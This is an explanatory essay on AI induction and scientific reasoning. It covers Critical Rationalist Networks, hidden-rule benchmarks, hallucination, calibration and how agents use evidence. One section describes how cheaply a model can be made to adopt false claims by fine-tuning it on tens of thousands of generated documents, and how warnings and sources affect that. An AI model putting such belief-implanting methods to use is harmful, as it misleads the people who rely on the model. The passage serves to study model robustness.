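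All three systems label at least 89% of new structures correctly, but the CRN recovers more than three times as many rules as either end-to-end network. This is the central finding, because a test of prediction alone would have made the end-to-end networks look nearly as good as the CRN, even though they missed most of the rules.

Labelling accuracy is high partly because some Odeen rules hold for almost every structure and others for almost none, so always giving the more common label would score well on those. Another reason is that a wrong rule can agree with the right one most of the time. One test game used the rule from the worked example, "zero blue touching red pyramid". The CRN found it and labelled every new structure correctly. The network that writes text produced "zero blue touching red" and got 85% of the labels right. That rule gives a wrong answer only when a blue piece touches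 a red block and no blue piece touches a red pyramid.

If anything, the scoring overstates how well the end-to-end networks did. In the same game, the labels-only network mislabelled 9% of the structures but still received credit for recovering the rule, because the true rule was the closest match.

The network that writes text did even worse at stating rules. Judged by its labels, it recovered 22.5% of the rules, but it stated only 3.5% correctly, because its design doesn't require its labels to follow from the text it writes. In one game it labelled 89% of structures correctly but wrote the meaningless rule "zero 1 blue touching or or".

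In a CRN, the written rule determines the labels, and people can edit that rule. Norelli and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant has two unpaid loans and lives in a district where many people default. The bank could delete the part about the district and run the interpreter on the application again.

Physics provides evidence of the same gap outside Odeen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted planets' paths, even in solar systems it had not seen. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler also predicted planets' paths, using geometric patterns such as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived those patterns from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems.

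To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's laws, the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that matched those predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of the data.

A transformer can avoid that failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer learns a Newtonian model if it is given only the two most recent points of an orbit, and a Keplerian one if it is given a long stretch. Two points are enough for Newton's laws because they give a planet's position and velocity. However, the network did not write out Newton's equations. The researchers found the Newtonian model by examining the network's internal activity, and they had to know what to look for, as people did with the chess concepts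 inside AlphaZero.

King explains why accurate prediction cannot settle whether a machine understands something: a network may predict well because it has captured a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody can explain or an accident of its training data. Testing it on more data of the same kind may not show which of these it has captured.

### What the learned interpreter contributes

Odeen only weakly supports the claim that a machine must learn its own interpreter. Replacing the learned interpreter with the exact one that had generated the labels lowered rule recovery from 77.7% to 75.4%. The learned interpreter did slightly better because it could handle badly formed conjectures such as "at least one pointing up". The exact one rejects this as ungrammatical, though its meaning is clear because only pyramids point anywhere in Odeen. With 500 training rules instead of 1,438, and the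 same 1,000 structures for each, the exact interpreter recovered more rules, 33.6% against 31.9%.

The better argument is that nobody can write an exact interpreter for ordinary language, which scientists use for many of their explanations. Norelli and colleagues give the example "After the small tower, turn right". Most people could follow this direction, even though a dictionary defines a tower as a tall structure.

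With 10,000 training structures per rule, a CRN recovers 81% of the rules and takes 0.79 seconds per game. If its learned interpreter instead checks all 24,794 rules, it recovers 99% but takes 47.9 seconds per game. So in Odeen, a machine with a good interpreter needs the conjecture generator mainly to save time, and most of the problem is learning the language.

This would not be true of a much richer language. Odeen's grammar has 98 ways to count pieces, so allowing rules with three counts as well as two would add about 3.8 million rules. Checking them all would take about two hours per game at the same speed. Scientists have no complete list of possible explanations to check, so a good source of conjectures matters far more in science than in Odeen.

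The CRN's advantage also depends on having enough training data. With only 500 rules and 100 structures for each, it recovered 10.9% of the test rules, while the labels-only network recovered 11.7%. The learned interpreter was part of the problem, because it mislabelled 8% of structures even when given the correct rule. At that rate, the true rule would seem to fail on two or three of the 32 examples, and a false rule could easily look better.

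To learn the language, the networks needed many different rules, and more structures for each rule did not make up for having fewer rules. With 1,438 rules and 100 structures for each, the CRN recovered 40.2% of the test rules. With 500 rules and 10,000 structures for each, it recovered 35.4%, even though it had about 35 times as many labelled structures in total.

### Phenomena that the language cannot express

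Every secret rule in Odeen is a sentence that the grammar can already produce. The "exactly two" test did not require a new concept, because training had covered both words. Scientists, however, often have to explain things for which their language has no words. Each of the 2¹¹⁷⁶⁴⁹ possible subsets of the 117,649 structures counts as a phenomenon, but at most 24,794 of them can be explained in Odeen's language. Some of the others are easy to explain in English, such as "the row is the same from left to right as from right to left". In a game with this secret rule, a CRN would choose a wrong rule or, in its stricter version, might return "unknown".

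Norelli and colleagues see some benefit in a restricted vocabulary. If no training rule mentioned the direction of a pyramid, the interpreter would treat all pyramids alike, even if 90% of those in the data pointed up. Similarly, the designers of a lending system could leave out words for skin colour. But a machine without words for direction could never discover that direction matters in cases where it does.

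An end-to-end network does not have this limitation, because it can make predictions without first expressing anything in a sentence. King notes that neural networks trained on protein sequences form internal representations of protein structure and function that nobody supplied. Scientists then have to work out what these representations mean. A network may therefore form a useful concept that it has no word for. A CRN can state its explanations, but only in the words it already has.

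Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts the "vocabulary gap". Their examples of such concepts are negative numbers, which gave meaning to calculations that mathematicians had considered impossible, and entropy, which let physicists describe regularities that were hard to see in older terms. They think current AI systems are good at searching and recombining an existing vocabulary but rarely extend it on their own.

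They propose two conditions for a new concept to be worth having. The first is that it shortens solutions across a whole family of problems by more than the concept itself costs to define:

cost of the concept + total length of solutions with it < total length of solutions without it

Length here means the length of the shortest solution that a search of limited size can find, and it counts as infinite if the search finds nothing. The second condition is that the search can now solve some problems it could not solve before. A word for "symmetrical" would be valuable in Odeen if many phenomena involved symmetry.

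Cao and Yang's conditions do not work well together as stated. If one problem is unsolvable without the new concept, the total on the right is infinite, so any concept that makes the whole family solvable passes the first condition, however long its definition is. A saving makes sense only for problems that already had solutions.

Programs can invent concepts in a limited way. King mentions AM and EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed in the 1970s and 1980s to generate concepts and conjectures. Cao and Yang cite DreamCoder, which solves programming tasks and turns fragments that recur in its solutions into functions that it reuses on later tasks. But people choose DreamCoder's tasks and decide what counts as success. According to King, getting a machine to invent concepts that its designers never specified is an unresolved challenge.

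A machine would also need to know which of its new concepts to keep. Cao and Yang call this problem the "verifier gap". In Odeen, a machine can immediately check a conjecture against the 32 labels, but the value of a new concept may become clear only through later theories and experiments, some of which nobody could have described without it. Human science partly gets round this because many researchers pursue ideas with no obvious use, and some of those ideas turn out to matter.

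Cao and Yang ask whether a model that had never encountered mathematics would form the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, and whether it would reuse that concept. They say no current system does this. Testing ordinary language models cannot settle the question, because their training text is full of numbers. A fair test would need a small world like Odeen, where the experimenters control every word the machine has seen.

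## Can language models find a hidden rule from examples?

A Critical Rationalist Network has to learn Odeen's language from nothing, but a language model already knows English, so a hidden-rule game mainly tests how well it does induction, which is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. In 2023, Norelli thought that language models still lacked good reasoning, citing a test derived from Odeen that they had failed completely. Newer models often succeed at harder games, though they still miss rules that many people find.

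### The Symbol Interpretation Task

Norelli's group wrote the test for BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors to probe the limits of language models. Each question begins with a key that gives the meaning of each emoji, such as a red square or a blue circle. It then shows two rows of six emojis, along with five sentences such as "There are at most two yellow squares." The right answer is the sentence that fits both rows.

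The model never has to think of a rule, because the question supplies the candidates. Its job is the same as the interpreter's in a CRN. Five versions of the task differ only in the key:

| Version | What the key does | What the version isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Gives each emoji its natural name, such as "red square" | Reading the rows and reasoning about them |
| Agnostic, emoji side | Uses unrelated emojis for the pieces | Attaching familiar words to new symbols |
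| Agnostic, name side | Gives the pieces meaningless names, such as "X Y" | Reasoning with placeholders, as in computer code |
| Tricky | Spells the names backwards, as in "der reauqs" | Combining a new definition with another skill |
| Adversarial | Gives familiar emojis names that conflict with their usual meaning | Overriding a meaning learned in training |

The largest version of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, scored 21.9% on this task, where random guessing would score 20%. Two smaller versions scored 19.0% and 19.9%. People averaged 36.8%, and the best of them scored 100%. BIG-bench's organisers gave 24 of the tasks to people as well as models, and this one had the widest gap between human and model scores.

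Only the best human raters fully solved the task, although Norelli describes it as fully solved by humans. The human average is less than 17 points above chance. The average would be the same if about a fifth of the raters had answered everything correctly and the rest had guessed.

The result is also weak evidence about reasoning. No model did significantly better than chance on any of the five versions, so comparing them could not show which skill was missing. A model that couldn't tell the emojis apart would score about 20% however well it reasoned. All the models date from 2022 or earlier, and scores for later ones are hard to find, so evidence about current models has to come from other games.

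### Why confirming a guess is not enough

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one obeyed it, and they stated the rule once they felt sure. Success rates were low. People tended to start with a theory such as "even numbers increasing by two", but the rule was "any increasing sequence". A successful round might go like this:

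| Triple | Player's theory | Theory's prediction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Even numbers increasing by two | Yes | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Even numbers increasing by two | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 5, 7 | Even numbers increasing by two | No | Yes |
| 1, 5, 20 | Any numbers increasing by two | No | Yes |
| 9, 6, 1 | Any increasing numbers | No | No |

The first two tests could not expose the mistake, because every triple that fits the player's theory also fits the real rule. A player who kept proposing such triples would hear "yes" every time and grow more confident in a wrong answer. The first useful test was 3, 5, 7, which did not fit the theory. Psychologists call the habit of looking only for agreement "confirmation bias".

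Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, draw on a more careful analysis that Joshua Klayman and a colleague published in 1987. A positive test is a case that should fit the rule if the theory is right, and a negative test is a case that should not. Which kind is useful depends on how the set of cases that the theory allows, H, relates to the set that the rule allows, R:

- If H is too narrow (H ⊂ R), only a negative test can refute the theory, by getting a "yes".
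- If H is too broad (H ⊃ R), only a positive test can refute it, by getting a "no".
- If H and R partly overlap, either kind can.

If Wason's rule had been "even numbers below 20 increasing by two", the triple 20, 22, 24 would have refuted the player's theory immediately. So positive tests are a mistake only in some situations, and a good player has to consider how the current theory might be wrong.

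Bertolazzi and colleagues built 100 games in which the player's first theory is likely to be too narrow. They used words instead of numbers because language models have very probably read about Wason's experiment. A game might start with a bat, a bird and a tarsier, all vertebrates, when the hidden category is "animal". The model has 20 turns, and on each turn it either tests three more words or guesses the category. A player who suspects "vertebrate" would learn nothing new from testing a dog, an eagle and a salmon, but would find out that the category is wider by testing a beetle, an octopus and a worm.

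The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of its games, and 27% of its tests were positive. It is a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Models without that training won only 33% to 41% of their games, and between 66% and 82% of their tests were positive. A statistical model of all 1,200 games gives the relationship as

log-odds of winning = 1.96 − 4.15b,

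where b is the share of positive tests. For a typical language model, this means winning about 71% of games when a quarter of the tests are positive, and about 24% when three quarters are.

The formula describes a correlation, and a player that has run out of ideas may make positive tests because it is already losing. Still, there is a logical reason why negative tests work in these games, so they probably caused at least some of the wins. The same habit would hurt in games where the first theory is usually too broad. A second copy of each model answered the player's tests, and its occasional mistakes had little measurable effect on who won.

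The models had other problems besides confirmation bias. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their spelling, rather than the things they named. Some of the stronger models reached the right category and then abandoned it, or used up their turns without stating it. GPT-5.2-Chat won every game about animals, but most models won no more than 30% of the games about artifacts, a category that includes churches, guitars and missiles. No people played these games, so it is unclear whether a person would do better or worse than 75%.

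### Whether longer reasoning helps

A year earlier, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning models were worse at induction. They gave eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked what the rules were. Some rules were the usual ones or close to them. The researchers invented others, such as one that lets a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

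Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules, but they could have learned many of those from their training text, so the invented rules are a better test of induction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right about one invented chess rule 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

Jin and colleagues explain this by describing how error passes from one step of reasoning to the next. If e is the difference between the model's belief and the right answer, then step k changes it according to

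eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε.

Here α is how relevant the step is to the problem, ε is random error in carrying it out, and γ is the weight the step receives. A relevant step reduces the earlier error, while a misleading one, with negative α, increases it. The researchers conclude that reasoning has an ideal length, because the expected error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer.

That conclusion holds only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, and the equation doesn't explain why they would be. If γ stays constant and later steps are, on average, as relevant and as noisy as earlier ones, the expected squared error v follows vₖ = qvₖ₋₁ + c, where q and c are fixed positive numbers. Such a sequence rises throughout, falls throughout or stays level, so extra steps can't reduce the error at first and then increase it.

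In 40% to 61% of failed answers, depending on the game and the model, the main mistake was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. In other failures, the model generalised from too few examples or invented a rule that nothing in the record supported.

The researchers then changed the instructions without retraining the models. They told each model to list the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against further cases. They also gave the models worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and limited the length of the answer. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%. The reasoning models now did better than the others in most games, so they could have found many of the rules they had missed earlier.

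The conflict with FalsifyBench is probably due partly to size. Three of the four reasoning models in the 2025 study were small. Two had 32 billion weights, and the third was a "mini" version. In FalsifyBench, the small reasoning models GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B won only 12% and 21% of their games, fewer than any model without reasoning training. Size does not easily explain why OpenAI's o3, a larger reasoning model, also did badly at chess in 2025. But the newer results make it hard to argue that reasoning step by step is bad for induction in general.

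### Finding the rule and labelling examples

Neither study used pictures, and the models in the 2025 study could not run their own tests. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) came partway to real Zendo with a text version in which language models proposed their own arrangements, and *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) adds pictures.

In ZendoWorld, a player starts with two pictures of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, one labelled as fitting the secret rule and the other as breaking it. As in Zendo, the player then designs new scenes and earns guesses at the rule by correctly predicting their labels. The game ends when the player finds the rule or has seen 30 labelled scenes.

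The 28 rules range from simple counts ("at least 3 blue pieces") through comparisons and odd or even numbers to relations such as one piece pointing at another. The researchers tested four agents on them:

- The direct agent shows a language model all the labelled pictures and asks it for the next scene or for the rule.
- The Bayesian agent has the model propose rules in English, turns them into code and keeps those that best account for the labels. It extends the method of *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024).
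- The program-search agent has the model name the shapes, properties and relations in the pictures. An ordinary search program then combines these into rules.
- The purpose-built agent has no language model. Its vision network trained on ZendoWorld scenes, and its search program uses almost the same formal language as the secret rules.

The first three agents need a language model that accepts images. The table gives their results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the last column, the agents received a written list of the pieces and their positions instead of a picture.

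| Player | Games won from pictures | Correct predictions from pictures | Games won from written lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | 33.6% | 36.2% | 58.6% |
| Bayesian agent | 27.1% | 79.6% | 22.9% |
| Program-search agent | 35.7% | 62.2% | 54.3% |
| Purpose-built agent | 92.1% | 70.8% | 96.4% |
| People (six of the games) | 73.3% | 53.9% | Not tested |

GPT-5-mini also reached 35.7% from pictures, as the direct agent. Two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, never won more than 16.4% of games. In a larger set of 100 games, these two found no rules that joined two conditions with "and" or "or", and no rules about how pieces relate to each other.

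A fair comparison includes only the six games that both people and agents played. People won 44 of 60 attempts (73%), and the best agent that used a language model won 12 of 30 (40%). The size of the gap is uncertain because the human sample was just 19 volunteers from the researchers' institution.

Accuracy at predicting labels was an even worse indicator of success at finding rules in ZendoWorld than in Odeen. The Bayesian agent made the most correct predictions but won the fewest games, while people predicted little better than a coin toss and won most of theirs. Part of the reason is that ZendoWorld players make predictions about scenes they designed themselves. If a scene is a good experiment, its label depends on which of the remaining possible rules is correct, so no player can predict it reliably. An agent that keeps building scenes with easily predicted labels will score well but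 learn little. This doesn't explain the direct agent's 36.2% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

The problem shows more clearly in how well the guessed rules fitted scenes the player had already seen. People's guesses agreed with about 90% of the known labels on average, while those of the Bayesian and program-search agents agreed with less than 80% for most of the game. These agents were proposing rules that the evidence had already refuted.

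### Failures of seeing and failures of inference

A player can miss a rule because it misreads the pictures or because it draws the wrong conclusion from what it sees. The written lists help separate these two causes because they don't require the player to interpret pictures.

With them, the program-search agent's win rate rose by 19 to 46 percentage points, depending on the language model, so its main weakness had been perceiving the scenes. Some of that weakness may be specific to computer-generated scenes, which look unlike the photographs that models usually train on. The direct agent's win rate rose by about 25 points with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4, rose less with GPT-5-mini, and fell with Qwen3.8. The Bayesian agent improved only with GPT-5-mini and never won more than 23% of games, so most of its failures came from inference.

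For example, the program-search agent, working from written lists, found the rule "an even number of blocks" in all 20 of its games across the four language models. The direct agent had the same information and found it in 3 of 20. The search program had an advantage because its vocabulary already included "even" and "odd".

A fixed vocabulary can also keep an agent from finding a rule. The researchers deliberately left one relation out of the purpose-built agent's language, and the agent never found the rule that needed it, "the same number of blue pieces and red pieces". The direct agent, using GPT-5.6 Terra, found this rule in all five games it played from pictures, but in only two of the five it played from written lists. A language model can state a rule in any words it knows, which gives it an advantage over both the purpose-built agent and the CRN.

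Bad experiments were another weakness. Let p be the probability that a scene fits the secret rule, given the rules that remain possible. The information that the player can expect from testing the scene, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 when the remaining rules split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Scenes from the purpose-built agent averaged 0.54 bits, and randomly generated scenes averaged 0.39. None of the three agents that used GPT-5.6 Terra averaged more than 0.25, so they would have learned more by building scenes at random. About a quarter of the Bayesian agent's scenes were exact repeats of earlier ones.

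But bad experiments probably explain only a small part of the losses. Working from written lists, the purpose-built agent won 135 of 140 games when it chose its scenes carefully and 134 when it built them at random. Thirty scenes are enough to identify almost any of these rules if the player can come up with the right one. The Bayesian agent checked its rules against the labels and still did badly because it often failed to come up with the right rule.

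### Whether language models still lack reasoning

Norelli's claim is out of date if it means that language models cannot reason from examples. Given written lists, GPT-5.6 Terra found more than half of ZendoWorld's rules without a search program or a set of candidates to choose from. There are far too many possible rules for it to have done this by luck. AI's recent mathematical proofs are also evidence of reasoning, but they show deduction, which is working out what must follow from given assumptions. A model could be excellent at deduction and still draw careless conclusions from a handful of examples.

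The three studies do support a narrower claim, that the models they tested are unreliable at induction. These models fail to use evidence they already have, and they do much worse when a rule combines several conditions. None of the studies tested the best models of December 2026, so we don't know how far this applies to them. ZendoWorld also ran the GPT models at a low reasoning setting, so its figures probably understate what current systems can do.

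The language model may not need to do all the reasoning itself. Working from written lists, Qwen3.8 won 2% of the games as the direct agent and 49% when a search program looked for the rules. An artificial scientist could likewise get much of its reasoning from ordinary software, as long as something else supplied the concepts to search with.

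## Do language models weigh evidence and recognise their own ignorance?

Some agents in ZendoWorld proposed rules that contradicted evidence they already had. In 2023, Norelli gave three reasons to expect such errors from language models: they fabricate because they have no internal check against reality, they accept every training example uncritically, and they cannot tell what they do not know. Research from 2025 and 2026 contradicts the strongest version of each claim, but weaker versions still describe real faults.

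### Fabrication and the check against reality

People writing about the world often think of a sentence that fits the text, then discard it because it isn't true. Norelli argues that language models lack the signal that leads people to discard such sentences, so they keep them. The resulting falsehoods, called hallucinations, include invented historical facts and references to works that don't exist. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days.

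One possible cause is that a network trained on text has no model of the world to compare a sentence with. Norelli did not think this was a permanent limit, and cited a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which a network learned to predict Othello moves from written game records. The network formed an internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed when the researchers altered that representation.

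Language models also have something like an internal signal for truth. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activity as it processed true and false answers to 200 questions. The probe could then separate true from false statements in other collections. But when the researchers trained the model further on false documents, the probe classified most of the new falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. The signal reflects what the model has learned, so it cannot replace observation.

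A model can check its answer better by working through the problem in writing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. An agent can also run a program or an instrument, which gives it a check outside the model.

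### How surprising text changes a model

Before each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, the training loss is −log p. The gradient of this loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1, so training raises that score in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − p.

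| Probability the model gave to the token | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Training raises the score of an unexpected token with probability 0.01 almost ten times as strongly as that of an expected token with probability 0.9. Norelli concludes, borrowing a phrase from Andrew Trask, that models treat contradiction as "a higher truth than agreement".

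That conclusion does not follow, because contradictions are usually rarer than agreement. Suppose that a fraction f of documents complete a sentence with one word and the rest with another. The average push on the first word's score is

f(1 − p) − (1 − f)p = f − p,

which is zero when p = f. The rare word pulls hard but seldom, the common word pulls weakly but often, and the model settles at a probability that matches the share of documents. In effect it counts documents. Scientists would object to this because it ignores how each author came to know the answer. They would have less reason to object to the large updates, since an unexpected result should teach them more than an expected one once they have checked the instrument.

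Language models may do somewhat better than counting how often each answer appears in their training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. To find out why, the researchers trained networks on mathematics problems that appeared equally often with right and wrong solutions. They also point out a flaw in earlier measurements. If the errors take N different forms, a network that only copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, so it appears to favour the truth. The paper's title attributes the preference that copying can't explain to compression. A single correct method takes less room to store than many unrelated mistakes, but a consistent falsehood could be just as compact.

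### Training on false documents

Slocum and colleagues tested how well a language model learns falsehoods that its training documents consistently present as true. They chose 24 false claims, from plausible news to obvious nonsense, and had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents in which each claim was true. They then trained the model Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using 40,000 documents about that claim mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

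The model adopted most of the claims. After training on documents that gave the baking temperature for cakes as 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, it used the higher temperature in tasks such as writing software for an oven. It also kept most of the false claims after four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out the contradictions they caused. In a separate test, giving a reasoning model more time to think did not consistently make it less likely to accept such claims.

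It usually took 2,000 to 10,000 training documents for a model to adopt a false claim, so one false statement is not enough. But this offers little protection against someone who wants to mislead a model, since a full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 to generate.

The model's prior knowledge somewhat limited the effect of training. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability the model gave a claim before training was a good predictor of how strongly it adopted the claim afterwards. The error formula suggests one reason. The pull on a token cannot exceed 1, so each example pulls hardly more on a claim with probability 0.0001 than on one with probability 0.01. But the less probable claim starts at −9.2 instead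 of −4.6 on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), so it has to rise twice as far to reach even odds.

Scrutiny would involve asking where a claim came from, which that resistance doesn't require. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones and found no strong effect. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report that models come to believe a claim even when the training documents flag it as false. A likely reason is that the model still learns to predict the sentences around the warning, which describe the claim.

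However, models are somewhat sensitive to sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) suggested that training can teach a model which kinds of document to rely on. In informal experiments that followed up *Negation Neglect*, the LessWrong user gabeorosan found that a plain denial did little to reduce the model's belief in a claim, but that attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny the claim, reduced it significantly.

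These experiments are a hard test because the new documents presented only one side, whereas ordinary training data would also include documents with the correct claim. The experiments also tested claims learned in training, but an agent reads most new evidence in its prompt, and models give up claims from a prompt more easily. Slocum and colleagues used prompts to persuade a model of the same falsehoods, and it often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same weakness even in models trained to accept facts stated in their prompts.

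The opposite fault may matter more for an artificial scientist. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a familiar association from training can outweigh the evidence in a prompt. A model that favours what its training data repeats over new evidence will be slow to detect when an experiment contradicts the textbooks.

### Confidence, guessing and "I don't know"

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. By this measure, language models could already assess their own knowledge when Norelli wrote that they could not. In OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs.

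Calibration does not prevent false answers, and may even require some. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an early version of this argument, and Kalai and colleagues extend it. They turn a language model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ.

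Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For people's birthdays, no pattern separates true dates from false ones, so the classifier must often be wrong. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a calibrated model therefore has to make mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

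Developers can avoid this result by giving up calibration in that sense. For example, a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations largely on how models are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

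They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with confidence c can then expect c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if c is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure, the choice looks like this:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
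|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. So developers can teach models to abstain, though rewarding abstention too much reduces the number of right answers.

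Another method Norelli discusses is to have the model generate several answers and admit ignorance if they disagree. This would have worked when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. But it would miss a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly, such as the baking temperature, because the answers would all agree.

A scientist has to recognise when nobody knows the answer to a question, as well as when they don't know it themselves. The first kind of ignorance matters most in research, but none of these results covers it. Benchmark questions have known answers, so a calibrated model only has to estimate whether it can answer them correctly.

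### How agents use the evidence they collect

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined what agents do when they can check their ideas against observations. They ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight domains. Four domains mainly require carrying out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, predicting the properties of materials with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, requires searching through many routes. The other three depend on forming and testing hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the metal ions in a solution, and inferring the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

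The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple scaffolds. In one, the model writes its reasoning and actions as a single stream of text, and in the other it calls tools through a structured interface. The best combinations of model and scaffold scored close to full marks on the easier simulation and surface tasks, but no combination reached 60% on the hardest versions of the spectra and ion tasks.

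To study the reasoning itself, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to annotate 626 traces, the full records of individual runs. The model labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, and linked steps that depended on each other. The researchers then counted the traces that contained certain patterns. For example, evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later judgment or hypothesis.

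| Pattern in the trace | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Refutation led to a revised belief | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests converged | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In two runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disregarded evidence it already had when working out molecular structures. In one, it obtained a list of 20 candidates, including the right one, but ignored the list and guessed structures one at a time. DENDRAL, an AI program from 1965, worked out structures by listing the candidates and eliminating those that did not match the spectrum. In the other run, the molecule Claude proposed should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three.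 Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted isopropyl ester as its answer.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried starting agents partway through a successful earlier run. In the machine-learning domain, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate. In the spectra, ion and synthesis domains, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

The researchers then estimated what success depends on. They gave each model 20 to 25 reasoning questions per domain and a separate set of knowledge questions to estimate its abilities. In a statistical model of the results, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task's domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that developers need to improve the underlying models, because better scaffolds will not fix the problem.

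### What the percentages can and cannot show

The 68% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every trace in which the agent left even one piece of evidence unused. An agent that collected 20 results and had a 5% chance of neglecting each would ignore something in 64% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, may have the highest rate in the table because it tended to make the most tool calls. The rate was higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in those that depend on hypotheses (60%), and an unused result may do little harm when the agent is following a known procedure.

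A lack of revision isn't always a fault either, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. The 26% figure would be more informative if it were calculated only over runs in which evidence had refuted a hypothesis.

The annotation method probably also exaggerates the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in short overlapping windows and was told to draw only links that the text explicitly supported, leaving out any it was unsure of. An agent that used an early result much later, or without saying so, could therefore appear to have ignored it. Three experts checked 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels they reviewed. This is good evidence that the annotated links are real but weaker evidence that none are missing, and most of the failure patterns consist of missing links. The annotator was also one of the models under test, although its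 own traces did not score well on ignored evidence.

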